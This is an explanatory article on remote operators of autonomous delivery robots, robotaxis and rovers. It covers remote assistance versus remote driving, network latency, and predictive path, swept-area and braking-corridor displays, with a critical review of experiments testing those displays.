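# Remote Human Oversight of Autonomous Mobile Robots: Takeover Displays and the Value of Operator Attention

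## What do remote operators of mobile robots do?

An autonomous mobile robot navigates under the control of its own software. The term covers low carriers that move shelves in warehouses, small delivery robots that travel on pavements, and robotaxis, which are cars that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Companies that run these robots keep operators on call for when a robot cannot or should not continue alone. Operators monitor, advise or drive robots from a distance, usually from a desk with several screens. The takeover moment is when an operator becomes responsible for solving the robot's problem, whether by giving advice or by taking direct control.

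Such moments can be rare and still add up. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that Woowa Brothers' delivery robots in Seoul cover 99.2 per cent of their distance without human intervention. The fleet travels more than 7,000 kilometres a month, so at that rate people still intervene over about 56 kilometres each month.

### One blocked pavement, step by step

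A delivery robot carrying groceries might come to a builder's skip blocking the pavement. Its sensors detect the skip, its planning software finds no way past, and the robot stops. It then sends a control room a request with its identity, its position and a short description of the problem. The request appears in a list on an operator's screen. The operator clicks to accept it, which also shows colleagues that someone is handling it.

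The operator now sees camera pictures, a map and a report on the robot's technical state. The operator first checks whether the skip is the only obstacle, whether there is a dropped kerb and whether anything is coming along the road. The operator decides that the robot can go round by the gutter and marks a few waypoints, which are points the new route must pass through. The robot's software works out a drivable path through them, and the robot sets off, still braking by itself for anyone who steps in the way. The robot rejoins its old route once it is past the skip, and the operator closes the case.

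Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, timed a similar sequence with simulated road vehicles at the German Aerospace Center. Their 34 participants, who all had the kind of engineering qualification that German law requires for the job, sat at a desk with seven screens. In the scenario closest to the skip, a parked vehicle blocked the lane and participants had to set waypoints through the oncoming lane. With no other task to do, they took 7.6 seconds on average to accept the request and another 50.8 seconds to resolve it. In a second scenario, the vehicle's software could not determine whether it could go on because a puddle reflected nearby buildings. Resolving this took only 33.4 seconds after acceptance, because participants just had to look and give clearance.

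Operators would probably take longer in practice. Each participant had only one vehicle to look after and good reason to expect a request from it, whereas an operator in a working control room may be dealing with another robot's problem when a request arrives.

### Monitoring, assisting and driving

The skip episode is an example of remote assistance, in which the operator supplies information, approval or a suggested path, and the robot's software does all the driving. In remote driving, the operator controls speed and steering directly. In continuous monitoring, the operator watches one or more robots that are driving themselves, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

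| | Who notices the problem | Who steers | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | The operator, the robot's software, or both | The software | The robot is unwatched, and must stop if it relied on the operator for safety |
| Remote assistance | The software, which sends a request | The software, perhaps along a path the operator suggested | The robot waits, or continues within its own abilities |
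| Remote driving | Mainly the operator, from the video | The operator | Nobody is driving, and the robot must make itself safe |

Most of the vocabulary comes from road vehicles. In *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) found that companies, researchers and legislators use many different terms for the same jobs. The closest to a common reference is J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. It defines remote assistance as "event-driven", meaning that the operator gets involved only after something happens.

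That arrangement works only if the robot detects that it needs help. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on autonomous vehicle safety, argues that frequent calls for help may be bad for a company's costs, but the safety problem is the vehicle that should have called and did not, and is "driving confused without realizing it". A person watching continuously has at least a chance of catching that, but the work takes their whole attention. Woowa Brothers' operators once watched every robot all the time and now receive a task only when a robot needs help. Lee reports that one operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three. The robots also improved over the same period, so the increase is not due entirely to the change of method.

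"Monitoring" covers two different jobs. The *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes it as watching with very limited means to intervene, which fits someone who scans a fleet map for robots that have stopped moving. The other job is watching the video, ready to brake. The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023), advice to the British government from the law-reform body for England and Wales, counts the person doing this second job as a driver, even if the software steers the whole time, because they monitor "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention".

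The line between remote assistance and remote driving is also blurred. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways to help automated vehicles past road works, includes a method called trajectory guidance, in which the operator lays out the path and the vehicle follows it. The study classes this as remote assistance but acknowledges that an earlier classification treated it as remote driving, and that there is no sharp boundary between the two. Even the puddle example is hard to classify. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that recognising objects is part of the driving task, which J3016 reserves for the software during remote assistance. On a strict reading, an operator may clear the vehicle to proceed but may not tell it that the object ahead is a puddle.

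A more practical test is whether the operator or the software is responsible for braking if a child runs out while the robot is following the operator's waypoints. If the software is responsible, the operator is assisting. BSI (2023), the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, likewise excludes the driving task and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance.

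### When the link fails

If the connection drops, a robot that is standing still and waiting for advice can keep waiting, but a robot being driven remotely loses its driver while it is moving. Trilvee, a company that was preparing to deliver hire cars by remote driving, told the Law Commission that its vehicle would then switch on its hazard lights, brake firmly and hold course. That may be enough on a straight, slow road, but on a bend it can carry the vehicle over the centre line and into oncoming traffic. A vehicle that can follow its lane while it brakes avoids this, though another car may still hit it from behind.

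It would be even better for the vehicle to drive on to a safe stopping place. But the British Motorcyclists Federation told the Commission that a vehicle able to do this on any road would need most of the abilities of an autonomous one. Remote driving would then depend on the technology it was meant to substitute for. This objection is strongest on fast roads. The transport research company TRL thought that an emergency stop might be acceptable at low urban speeds, and it is easier still to accept for a pavement robot moving at walking pace.

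Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the safe stopped state that a robot reaches by itself when it cannot continue. For example, a robotaxi with a failed sensor might pull onto the hard shoulder and halt there. AVSC (2023), a best-practice document from an industry safety consortium, also makes this part of ordinary remote assistance, since a vehicle whose circumstances exceed its design first brings itself to such a state and can then request help. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the text of the state's new rules for autonomous vehicles, tightens the wording by replacing an older phrase about a "low-risk operating condition" with "stable, stopped condition". A stable, stopped robot can still pose a risk, as when a delivery robot stops on a pedestrian crossing.

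### Why delay matters more to a driver than to an adviser

Latency is the delay in communication between robot and operator. One-way latency is the delay in one direction, such as the time a camera image takes to travel from the robot to the operator's screen. Round-trip latency also includes the time the operator's command takes to travel back. With a round trip of half a second, an operator might press the brake in response to a scene that is already a quarter of a second old, and the robot would receive the command a quarter of a second later.

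Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the American robotaxi company's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds for operators in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Waymo uses the link only for advice, which its software may reject. If someone drove a car remotely over the slower connection, with the same delay in each direction, the car would travel 6.7 metres at 30 miles an hour during the half-second round trip. Coco Robotics' newest delivery robot, which can reach 13 miles an hour on streets and bike lanes (Jones, 2026, *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*), would travel 2.9 metres at that speed, and a robot at walking pace would travel about 0.7 metres. The operator's reaction time would add to these distances.

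In remote assistance the robot is often standing still, so it covers no ground during a network delay. A half-second delay would add less than one per cent to the 58 seconds that the German participants needed, from request to solution, for the blocked lane. If a pedestrian walks into the path after the operator has approved it, the onboard software responds without any network delay. J3016 accordingly sets no real-time requirement for remote assistance. German law went further. Schrank and colleagues explain that, as of 2023, it permitted only remote assistance on public roads and required that an operator's interventions never be time-critical.

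The Law Commission cites driving research in which variation in the lag, known as jitter, made good performance harder than the lag itself did. A driver can learn to compensate for a fixed half-second delay by turning the wheel early, but this doesn't work when the delay keeps changing.

### From teleoperation to supervision

Efforts to avoid this problem shaped the history of the field. In 1921, engineers at an Ohio air base drove a car by radio from an army truck 30 metres behind it. *Vehicle Teleoperation Interfaces* (Fong and Thorpe, 2001) traces teleoperation, the operation of a vehicle at a distance, through the target drones of the 1940s, the tethered submersible with which the US Navy recovered an atomic bomb in 1966, and the Soviet Lunokhod 1, which covered 10,540 metres of the Moon in eleven months. The traditional method was direct control, with a joystick and a video picture.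 It was tedious, tiring and prone to error when signals were delayed, and unworkable for a rover on Mars, many minutes away by radio. The alternative was supervisory control, in which the operator divides a problem into subtasks and the robot carries out each one while keeping itself safe. The engineer Thomas Sheridan explained the term in a 1992 book by analogy with a supervisor and subordinates. Operators on Earth worked this way with the Sojourner rover on Mars in the 1990s, and the waypoints round the skip descend from that method. Fong and Thorpe observed that as robots gain autonomy, people use the interface less for control and more for monitoring and diagnosis. The display remains just as important, because somebody who has not been driving has to find out what went wrong.

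### What the operator knows, and at what effort

Finding out means gaining situation awareness, which is knowing what is around the robot, what it means and what will happen next. The usual model, which the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995, treats these as three levels, each depending on the one before. An operator looking at the blocked pavement might see a van beside the skip, understand from its lit indicator that the driver is about to leave, and predict that the van will pull across the robot's detour.

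Each level can fail at a distance. Depth is hard to judge on a flat screen, and a remote driver can't feel through the brakes that the road is icy. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* describes a crash involving a Coco Robotics robot. The company found that dull light had made the glass of a bus shelter hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and that the remote operator had chosen a route through the shelter. That route was reasonable only if the space was empty.

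Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. Placing the same waypoints takes more effort when the operator is also on the telephone with a customer. Schrank and colleagues imitated this by having participants compare spoken digits with earlier ones as they worked. Participants took nearly seven seconds longer to resolve the vehicle's problem when they compared each digit with the one two back than when they compared it with the one just before. Their times on the harder version did not differ statistically significantly from their times with no digit task, but they had always done the trials without digits first, so practice may have hidden some of the slowdown.

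Handling the blocked lane took 58 seconds, and the operator spent about 50 of them looking, deciding and marking out a route. This raises two questions. The first is what the operator needs to see in that time, especially whether displaying the robot's predicted path and the ground its body will cover along that path makes decisions faster and safer. The second is how valuable the operator's time is. An operator helping one robot cannot help the next, so how much a delay matters depends on how many other robots are likely to need help before it ends.

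## How does a screen show where the robot will go and how much room it needs?

An operator who sends a delivery robot round a builder's skip has to judge whether the robot will fit between the skip and the traffic. The camera picture isn't enough to judge this well, because it is out of date and usually leaves out the robot's own body. Designers of operator stations therefore draw the robot's predicted path over the picture or on a map. The path is computed from the robot's plan or the operator's commands, and shows where the robot should go over the next few seconds. A more detailed drawing also shows the swept area, which is all the ground that the robot's footprint (the outline of its body) will cover along the path.

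### Where the robot will be when a command arrives

Suppose a robot is driving straight ahead at 1 metre per second, and the round-trip latency is half a second, split equally between the two directions. When a picture reaches the screen, the robot is already 0.25 metres beyond the position shown. It travels another 0.25 metres while a command to turn is on its way, so it begins to turn 0.5 metres beyond that position.

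To find that point, the software starts from the robot's last reported pose, which is its position and heading, and the time at which the robot recorded it. It then takes the commands that the robot had not yet carried out at that time, including those still on their way, and works out their effect with three equations:

x′ = v cos θ  
y′ = v sin θ  
θ′ = ω

Here x and y give the robot's position on the ground, θ is its heading, v is its forward speed and ω is how fast it is turning. The dash means "rate of change of". The software moves time forward in small steps, perhaps a twentieth of a second each, and adds the resulting changes to x, y and θ at each step.

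Many small robots steer by running their left and right wheels at different speeds. The robot's forward speed is the average of the two wheel speeds, and its turning rate is the difference between them divided by the distance between the wheels. If the wheels are 0.5 metres apart and run at 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second, the robot moves at 1 metre per second and turns at 0.4 radians per second. After half a second it has turned 11 degrees but is only 5 centimetres to the side of a straight course. After two seconds it is 76 centimetres to the side.

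In *Every Move You Make*, Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026) used these equations to draw the path of a simulated rover on moon-like ground. Their simulator holds each key press in a queue for 2.56 seconds, the theoretical minimum round-trip delay between the Earth and the Moon, before the rover acts on it. The display runs the queued key presses through the equations to draw the path, so the path shows only movement the operator has already ordered. A further key press can add to the end of the path but cannot change the part nearest the rover.

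Road cars need a more complex model because their tyres slip sideways in bends. Tang Chen (2015), in *Methods for Improving the Control of Teleoperated Vehicles*, used one that merges the two wheels on each axle into one. The model is valid up to a sideways acceleration of about 4 metres per second squared on a dry road, but only about 0.5 on wet ice.

The prediction also depends on which data the software uses. Earlier displays for cars extrapolated from the speed and rate of turn that the car reported, which are already out of date when they arrive. *Far Out* (Graf, 2024) added the operator's steering input, which is available at the desk without delay. This reduced the prediction's average sideways error by 9.4 per cent in a simulated double lane change at 15 kilometres an hour with 400 milliseconds of round-trip latency. The software can also use the motion that the car's onboard controller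 has already planned, instead of assuming a constant speed and wheel angle. *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) tested this in a simulation with a 500-millisecond delay, where the simpler assumption cancelled the delay just as well.

All these methods require a known delay. Hosseini (2018), in *Conception of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems for Precise and Safe Control*, measured the total delay for video and commands over a commercial 4G network and found an average of 138 milliseconds and a maximum of 445. Software that used the average would misplace a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour by more than four metres in the worst case. Hosseini's station instead buffered the video to a constant delay of half a second, so the operator sees older pictures but the software can use one known delay for all of them.

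### From a line to a swept area

Once the software has a path, it places the footprint on the path at every step, turned to match the robot's heading. Together, these outlines make up the swept area. When the example robot drives straight ahead, the swept area is a strip 0.6 metres wide.

Turning in place takes more room than driving straight. Each corner of the robot is 0.5 metres from its centre, because √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, so a full turn about the centre needs a circle 1.0 metre across. A line showing the path of the robot's centre does not show this, because the centre stays still during the turn and its path is a single point. The robot could drive into a passage 0.9 metres wide and be unable to turn round in it.

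The position of the wheels also affects how much room the robot needs to turn. If it turns about an axle only 0.1 metres from its back end, its front corners swing out much further.

| What the example robot does | Room it needs |
|---|---|
| Drives straight | A strip 0.60 m wide |
| Follows a bend of 1 m radius, axle at mid-body | A band 0.66 m wide |
| Follows the same bend, axle 0.1 m from the back | A band 0.78 m wide |
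| Turns in place about its centre | A circle 1.00 m across |
| Turns in place about an axle 0.1 m from the back | A circle 1.52 m across |

In a bend, the inner side of the body comes closest to the centre of the curve at the rear axle, while the outer front corner travels furthest from it. The difference between these two distances is the width of the band of ground the body sweeps. The effect is larger for a car. A car 1.8 metres wide, with its nose 3.6 metres ahead of its rear axle, needs a band almost 2.4 metres wide if the middle of that axle follows a curve with a 10-metre radius. A display that draws a corridor only as wide as the car therefore leaves out more than half a metre of ground on the outside of the bend.

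Cardinaels and colleagues tested a path display that draws a line for each wheel and a third line between them, much like the guide lines of a car's reversing camera. This gives a better sense of width than a single line, but an operator still has to imagine the corners of the robot's body, which may stick out beyond the wheels.

The software then checks whether the swept area, usually with a safety margin added, overlaps any obstacle on the robot's map. A lamp post 0.45 metres to the side of the robot's centre line is 0.15 metres clear of the body as the robot drives past, but a corner hits the post if the robot stops level with it and turns in place. The check works only if the software places the footprint at small intervals. If it placed the footprint only once every 45 degrees of the turn, the swept area would be a star shape, and the check could miss a post standing between two of the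 points.

Even a correct calculation covers only the obstacles on the map. If the glass of the bus shelter in the Coco Robotics crash was missing from the robot's map, an overlap check would have shown the route through the shelter as clear.

### Four drawings that look alike

A curved band on the ground in front of a robot can mean at least four different things.

| Drawing | What the software computes it from | Main use |
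|---|---|---|
| Planned path | The route the robot's own software intends to follow | Approving or correcting a plan |
| Commanded path | The operator's steering and speed commands | Remote driving |
| Stopping path | Speed, steering and braking ability, assuming the robot starts to brake | Keeping a safe distance during remote driving |
| Envelope of deviation | The path plus the largest errors the designers allow for | Choosing a margin on loose or uneven ground |

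Confusing the planned path with the commanded path is dangerous. When the planned path ends at a wall, the plan is usually for the robot to stop there, but if the commanded path ends at a wall, the robot will hit it unless somebody steers or brakes. An operator who has just switched from approving plans to driving could easily wait for the robot to correct itself.

When an operator has to approve a path, the most useful drawing shows the path and all the ground the robot's body will pass over, up to the point where it rejoins its normal route. Latency does not shift the drawing while the robot stands still, so the operator can take several seconds to check that the robot's back corner will clear a skip, for example, or that the path does not cross a kerb the robot cannot climb.

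In one intermediate method, the operator draws the plan with driving controls. In Hosseini's version, the steering wheel sets how sharply the next piece of path curves and the accelerator sets its length. The operator confirms the piece with a button, the display turns it green, and the car drives it by itself. If the link fails, the car stops at the end of the last piece it received. Hosseini objected that the method is slow for city traffic. A single bend in one example took four pieces, and at 50 kilometres an hour an operator would have to send several pieces every second. The car also needs very accurate positioning to join the pieces. These objections matter much less for a pavement robot that can wait between pieces.

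In the design that *Trajectory Guidance* (2024) describes, the operator is still responsible for safety after confirming the path, watches the vehicle follow it and can trigger an emergency stop at any time. The vehicle also recomputes an emergency manoeuvre at every time step and carries it out if it loses its network connection or detects a collision risk. The operator therefore needs to see the stopping path as well as the planned path.

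For remote driving, the commanded path has to respond as soon as the operator moves the controls. It should also mark where the robot will be when a new command takes effect. In the example, the operator can no longer influence the first half metre of the path beyond the displayed position, so a display could shade that part differently.

### The Free Corridor and the Predictive Corridor

Tang Chen proposed the Free Corridor to handle a lost connection. The corridor is the area the car would cross if it began full braking at that moment. The display draws it on the video, and the operator has to drive so that it always stays free of obstacles. If the connection fails, the car brakes by itself along the corridor, which the operator has in effect already checked.

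The corridor's shape depends on how the car steers during the stop. If it holds the wheel still, the corridor is part of a circle. If it keeps turning the wheel at a steady rate, the corridor is a clothoid, a curve that tightens evenly with distance.

On a straight road the length is v² / (2gμ), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ describes the grip between tyre and road. At 50 kilometres an hour with a grip of 0.8, the car needs 12.3 metres. With half the grip it needs twice the distance. A bend makes the stop longer, because the tyres have to hold the car on its curve and have less grip left for braking. Tang Chen's formula for a steady bend of radius r is:

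braking distance = (r / 2) × arcsin(v² / (r g μ))

For a 50-metre radius at the same speed and grip, this gives 12.9 metres. The car also travels about 1.4 metres for every tenth of a second it takes to detect that the connection has gone.

The Free Corridor does not correct for latency. If the video is half a second old and the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, a corridor drawn from the car's position in the video starts almost seven metres too far back. Hosseini's display therefore predicted the car's current position, drew the car's front there as a rectangle in the delayed video, and attached the Free Corridor to the rectangle. In *The Predictive Corridor*, Graf, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2020) combined the rectangle and the corridor into one coloured band as wide as the vehicle, and added the operator's inputs to the prediction.

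The right length for that band is less clear. Graf's thesis adds the distance the car covers during the video delay, the operator's reaction, the command delay and the brakes' response to the braking distance. The reaction and the brakes' response take 1.15 seconds together and the delays take 0.4, so at 15 kilometres an hour the car travels about 6.5 metres before it starts to slow. The 2020 paper on the same display gives 115 milliseconds instead of 1.15 seconds, which would reduce this distance to 2.1 metres. Hosseini, whom both works cite for the figure, assumed one second for the reaction and 0.15 for the brakes, so the thesis probably has the right number. But the paper uses the smaller figure in its total, and the corridor that participants saw may have been more than four metres shorter than the thesis implies. The thesis also prints the braking distance as v² divided by the deceleration,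 which is twice the standard value.

Including the operator's reaction time creates a deeper problem, because a car that has lost its link brakes automatically, without waiting for anybody to react. The longer distance applies when the operator has to stop for something that appears on the screen. In Hosseini's figures, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 36.4 metres to stop for a hazard that the operator has to notice, with a total reaction time of 1.75 seconds. It needs about 14 metres if its own system triggers the brakes. A single band cannot show both distances, so a display for remote driving should probably mark two lines.

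Keeping a long corridor clear may also require driving unreasonably slowly on a winding road, at road works or beside parked cars, as Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*. A short corridor forces the car to brake almost as hard as it can, with no warning for a driver close behind. The researchers simulated sudden stops in about 186,000 traffic scenes on a city street, and a substantial share ended in rear-end collisions. They did not intend to estimate how often such crashes would happen on real roads, but their results show that a stop can be dangerous even when the corridor is clear, because the operator's drawing covers only the ground ahead.

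Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a vehicle which stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends up in a minimal risk condition. By that standard, the Free Corridor cannot replace onboard sensing.

### Showing how wrong the path might be

The envelope in Cardinaels and colleagues' study starts from the same path as their line drawing. The software then alters the wheel speeds to reflect the worst combination of six disturbances: wheel slip, differences between the motors, vibration, errors in measured wheel speed, slope, and gradual changes in wheel performance. It runs the altered speeds through the motion equations and draws the furthest left and right courses that result, with a see-through cone between them.

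The cone widens quickly because sideways drift grows roughly with the square of the delay. If one wheel of the example robot runs 5 per cent slow while the operator commands a straight line, the robot drifts about 1 centimetre to the side in half a second and almost 20 centimetres in two seconds. For a pavement robot on a good connection, the envelope may be too narrow to be worth drawing, but at lunar delays its width can determine whether a gap is passable.

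This envelope shows the worst case, so its edge is not a likely position for the robot. It accounts only for the disturbances the designers included. The cone starts at a point on the robot, so it bounds that point's path but not the space the body needs. To check whether the robot fits, the software would have to sweep the whole footprint along every path inside the cone.

An envelope can also cover what the operator might do. Schimpe, Majstorovic and Diermeyer (2022), in *Steering Action-aware Adaptive Cruise Control for Teleoperated Driving*, compute many possible steering actions, take the riskiest one and limit the vehicle's speed so that it could still stop safely. The operator does not have to interpret a drawing, but may need one to understand why the car slows down when no reason is visible.

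### Camera picture, map or view from behind

To draw a path on a camera picture, the software converts each point on the ground into a point on the screen. With a level camera, a ground point appears f × h / z pixels below the horizon, where h is the camera's height, z is the distance ahead and f is a number that describes the lens. If h is 0.5 metres and f is 800 pixels, a point 1 metre ahead lies 400 pixels below the horizon, and a point 2 metres ahead lies 200 pixels below it. The stretch between 7 and 8 metres takes up only 7 pixels. An operator can therefore judge nearby gaps well in this view but has little detail for judging exactly where a distant path ends.

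By the same calculation, a picture that extends 360 pixels below the horizon shows no ground closer than 1.1 metres from the camera. The example robot travels 0.5 metres before a new command takes effect, and if the camera is mounted on its front, none of that ground is in the picture. The circle the robot needs to turn in place is also out of view, because it extends only 0.1 metres beyond the front of the body and the rest is beside and behind it. Tilting the camera down or fitting a wider lens would show more of the ground in front, but not the area around the back corners.

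An overhead view shows the robot's footprint and swept area to scale in every direction, so it is better for tight turns and for approving a plan. However, the operator is looking at the robot's map, which may show an unexplained shape or nothing where a camera picture may show a puddle, or a person beside the path about to step off the kerb.

A third-person view shows a model of the robot from behind and above, as in many driving games. *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2023) describes predictive displays that place the vehicle at its estimated position in such a view. The operator sees the robot's body, path and obstacles together, but no camera is there, so software has to construct the scene. Hosseini also used a partly constructed scene, in a headset that combined camera pictures with virtual surroundings built from laser scans, because ordinary screens showed only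 part of the car's surroundings and sending video from every side needed a lot of network capacity.

*Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation* (Prakash, Vignati and colleagues, 2022) describes a display that shifts and stretches the delayed image so that it looks as if the camera were already at the vehicle's predicted position. The operator then does not have to imagine the difference between an old view and a new path. However, the altered image still cannot show anything that was hidden when the camera took it, such as what was behind a parked van.

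AI video models could in principle generate the missing picture. In *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) had five publicly available models generate the next eight frames, about half a second, from short clips of simulated driving. Without extra training, no model was accurate, stable from frame to frame and fast enough for live use all at once. At low resolution, one drifted towards a generic scene. That kind of failure is worse than a crude overlay because an operator may mistake an invented stretch of street for a real one, while a drawn line is easy to distinguish from the street.

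### Where the drawing goes wrong

The motion equations assume that the wheels roll without slipping. On wet leaves or loose gravel, a robot may turn less than the operator commanded or keep sliding after its wheels have stopped. *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* notes that predictions from a vehicle model get worse on slippery roads and in crosswinds. Methods without such a model use the vehicle's reported motion to correct their predictions, but the correction takes time. Overestimating grip is the dangerous error for a stopping path, because the drawn corridor is then shorter than the distance the robot needs to stop.

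If a robot's localisation is wrong, its swept area appears in the wrong place on the map. Errors in heading displace points more the farther away they are. If the heading estimate is off by 3 degrees, a point 5 metres ahead is 26 centimetres out of place, almost half the width of the example robot. A short path drawn on the camera picture is less affected, because the software only needs data on how the robot has moved since the camera took that picture. Hosseini therefore saw an advantage in direct driving with a predicted position, which does not require the car to have a highly accurate positioning system. Cardinaels and colleagues took the rover's position from their simulator, so their displays were not affected by this error.

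Most simple overlays treat the ground as flat, so they misplace the path on slopes. Suppose the example robot, with the same camera as before, stands on level pavement at the foot of a ramp that rises 2.5 centimetres per metre. A mark meant for a point 4 metres ahead appears on ground only 3.3 metres ahead, so the path can seem to stop short of an obstacle that the robot would reach. If the ramp falls at the same rate, the mark appears 5 metres ahead and the path looks too long. Cardinaels and colleagues avoided this error by making the drawing follow the terrain, whose exact shape was available from their simulator. A real robot would have to measure the surface with laser scanners or stereo cameras.

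A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.7 metres, more than the width of the example robot, in the half second between the camera taking a picture and the operator's command reaching the robot. The software can predict pedestrians' positions as it does the robot's, but Hosseini warned that separate markers for everybody in a busy street could overload the operator. The software also cannot mark a person who has only just come into view, because the data showing that person have not yet reached the operator's desk. Tang Chen designed the Free Corridor to prevent collisions with static objects only, and left the operator to predict how other people would move. Hosseini's solution was to have the car predict people's movements with its own cameras and brake by itself when their paths crossed its stopping distance.

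## Do predicted paths and footprints help operators drive?

Drawing a robot's predicted path can save a remote driver a lot of time when the delay is long, but the measured gains are smaller at delays of half a second or less. On slippery ground, the drawing may lead people to drive faster than they should. Researchers have mostly tested these displays on people with little or no experience who steered a simulated robot continuously, so the results are a weaker guide to what happens when an operator takes over a stationary robot and only has to approve a plan.

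### What delay does to a driver

People who control a robot through a noticeable delay tend to stop steering continuously. They give a command, wait until the video shows its result, and then give the next one. The engineer William Ferrell described this "move-and-wait" habit in 1965, in experiments with remote manipulators. It prevents the common mistake of steering again because the first command seems to have had no effect. But each wait lasts at least as long as the round-trip delay, so ten separate moves take at least 5 seconds longer with a half-second delay, and about 26 seconds longer with the 2.56-second delay between the Earth and the Moon.

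Delays well below half a second can make driving harder. Cardinaels and colleagues cite earlier studies in which delays of about 300 milliseconds increased errors and perceived workload. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, found the first statistically significant changes between 200 and 300 milliseconds, when people driving a mobile robot slowed down and strayed further from their course. Judging by the reported statistics, the experiment had only about ten participants, so it could easily have missed smaller effects at delays of 200 milliseconds or less.

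Software can fail more abruptly. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes 180 simulated runs in which a lane-keeping program steered from delayed pictures. It drove reliably until the one-way delay reached 150 to 225 milliseconds, and it completed far fewer runs at longer delays. A person might avoid this by slowing down, as Chen's participants did. Even so, these delays are realistic. The delay on Hosseini's 4G network sometimes rose to more than three times its average, so an operator could drive comfortably for most of a journey and then run into trouble.

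### Three displays for a 2.56-second delay

Cardinaels and colleagues compared three displays meant to help operators drive with a much longer delay. The 24 participants, who had never worked in telerobotics, drove a simulated rover over moon-like ground to a target as quickly as possible, within five minutes. Each participant drove once with delayed video alone and once with each display, in varying order, and could practise for up to 90 seconds each time.

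The Network display showed when commands would take effect. Each arrow key had a timeline, and every key press appeared as a green block that slid along it, reaching the end when the result became visible in the video. The Path display showed the rover's predicted wheel tracks, and the Envelope display showed the cone of worst-case drift.

| Display | Mean time | Runs that hit the time limit, out of 24 | Median number of long pauses | Mental demand, 0 to 20 |
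|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed video only | 198.5 s | 2 | 5 | 13.2 |
| Network | 204.2 s | 4 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| Path | 138.3 s | 0 | 1 | 7.3 |
| Envelope | 184.8 s | 2 | 1 | 9.3 |

Path reduced the median time by more than a third, from 209.9 seconds to 135.2. The effect size (r) was 0.65, and 0.5 is conventionally considered large. Path was also faster than Network (r = 0.80) and Envelope (r = 0.55). Envelope was 14 seconds faster than plain video on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Network made no reliable difference to time, pauses or mental demand.

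Mental demand is a single item on the NASA-TLX, a widely used workload questionnaire. Path lowered the score the most, and Envelope also lowered it reliably. Participants knew which display they were using when they rated how hard the task felt, and 18 of the 24 ranked Path as the most helpful, so some of the difference may reflect how much they liked it.

The researchers counted any gap of at least 2.56 seconds between commands as a long pause, which they took as a sign of move-and-wait driving. Participants paused less often with Path than with plain video, but their pauses were about as long. The researchers conclude that completion time depended on the number of pauses. Judging by their figures, though, this seems to explain only part of the gain. Each long pause was associated with about 4 extra seconds, and participants made an average of about four fewer per run with Path, which accounts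 for roughly 16 of the 60 seconds saved. The rest may have come from shorter hesitations or fewer wrong turns. The paper also gives an effect size of only 0.22 for the drop in pauses. With 24 people, an effect that small would not be significant if the researchers had calculated it like the others, so the figure may be a mistake.

### Why more information did not help more

Envelope did worse than Path, which is surprising because the middle of the cone is the same predicted path. Cardinaels and colleagues argue that a driver needs one future position to steer towards. Network gave accurate timing, but participants still had to work out where the rover would be by the time a command took effect. Envelope showed where the rover might end up, but some participants found the area too spread out to act on. One in effect turned the cone back into a path, saying that in the end "I mainly looked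 at the middle corner of the yellow surface".

I would be careful about concluding that drivers don't need to see uncertainty.

 

Envelope also left out the wheel tracks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding uncertainty. More importantly, the task rewarded only speed. Cliffs and boundaries kept the rover near its route, and the researchers did not measure accuracy separately, so the experiment was unlikely to show the benefit of a display that warns of possible drift. One participant did use Envelope as a warning, remarking that "you can see if the robot would hit a rock". Envelope was a poor steering aid in this experiment, but it might still prevent collisions in a task that counted them.

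### Smaller gains at shorter delays

Graf and colleagues tested the Predictive Corridor with a round-trip delay of 400 milliseconds, which is closer to the delay a robot on a city street would have. Their 32 participants drove a simulated car at up to 15 kilometres an hour on two courses, a standard lane change between cones and an emergency stop on a straight road. Each participant drove each course five times with the corridor and five times without it.

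Participants hit 0.74 fewer cones on average with the corridor. The researchers call this significant, but the result meets the usual 5 per cent threshold only on a one-sided test, which tests for improvement but not for harm. The two-sided p-value is about 7 per cent. Participants also improved with practice whether or not they had the corridor, so part of its benefit might fade for people who drive every day.

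In the emergency stop, participants stopped 0.56 metres further from the line when they had the corridor. Without it, they stopped closer to the line with each attempt. The researchers count the extra distance as a safety gain, which makes sense if the line represents a stationary car. Stopping short would be a disadvantage for a delivery robot that has to stop exactly at a loading point.

Two measures suggest that the corridor reduced workload, but each has a weakness. NASA-TLX scores were 2.25 points lower with the corridor, but the statistical test has only five degrees of freedom. One would expect that if the researchers had compared averages on the questionnaire's six scales instead of scores from the 32 participants. They also filmed participants with a thermal camera, because the nose tends to cool relative to the forehead under mental effort. Without the corridor, the temperature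 difference between nose and forehead was 0.31°C greater in the lane change and 0.24°C greater in the emergency stop. This comparison used all 32 participants, although skin temperature is an indirect sign of effort.

### How much of the benefit comes from prediction?

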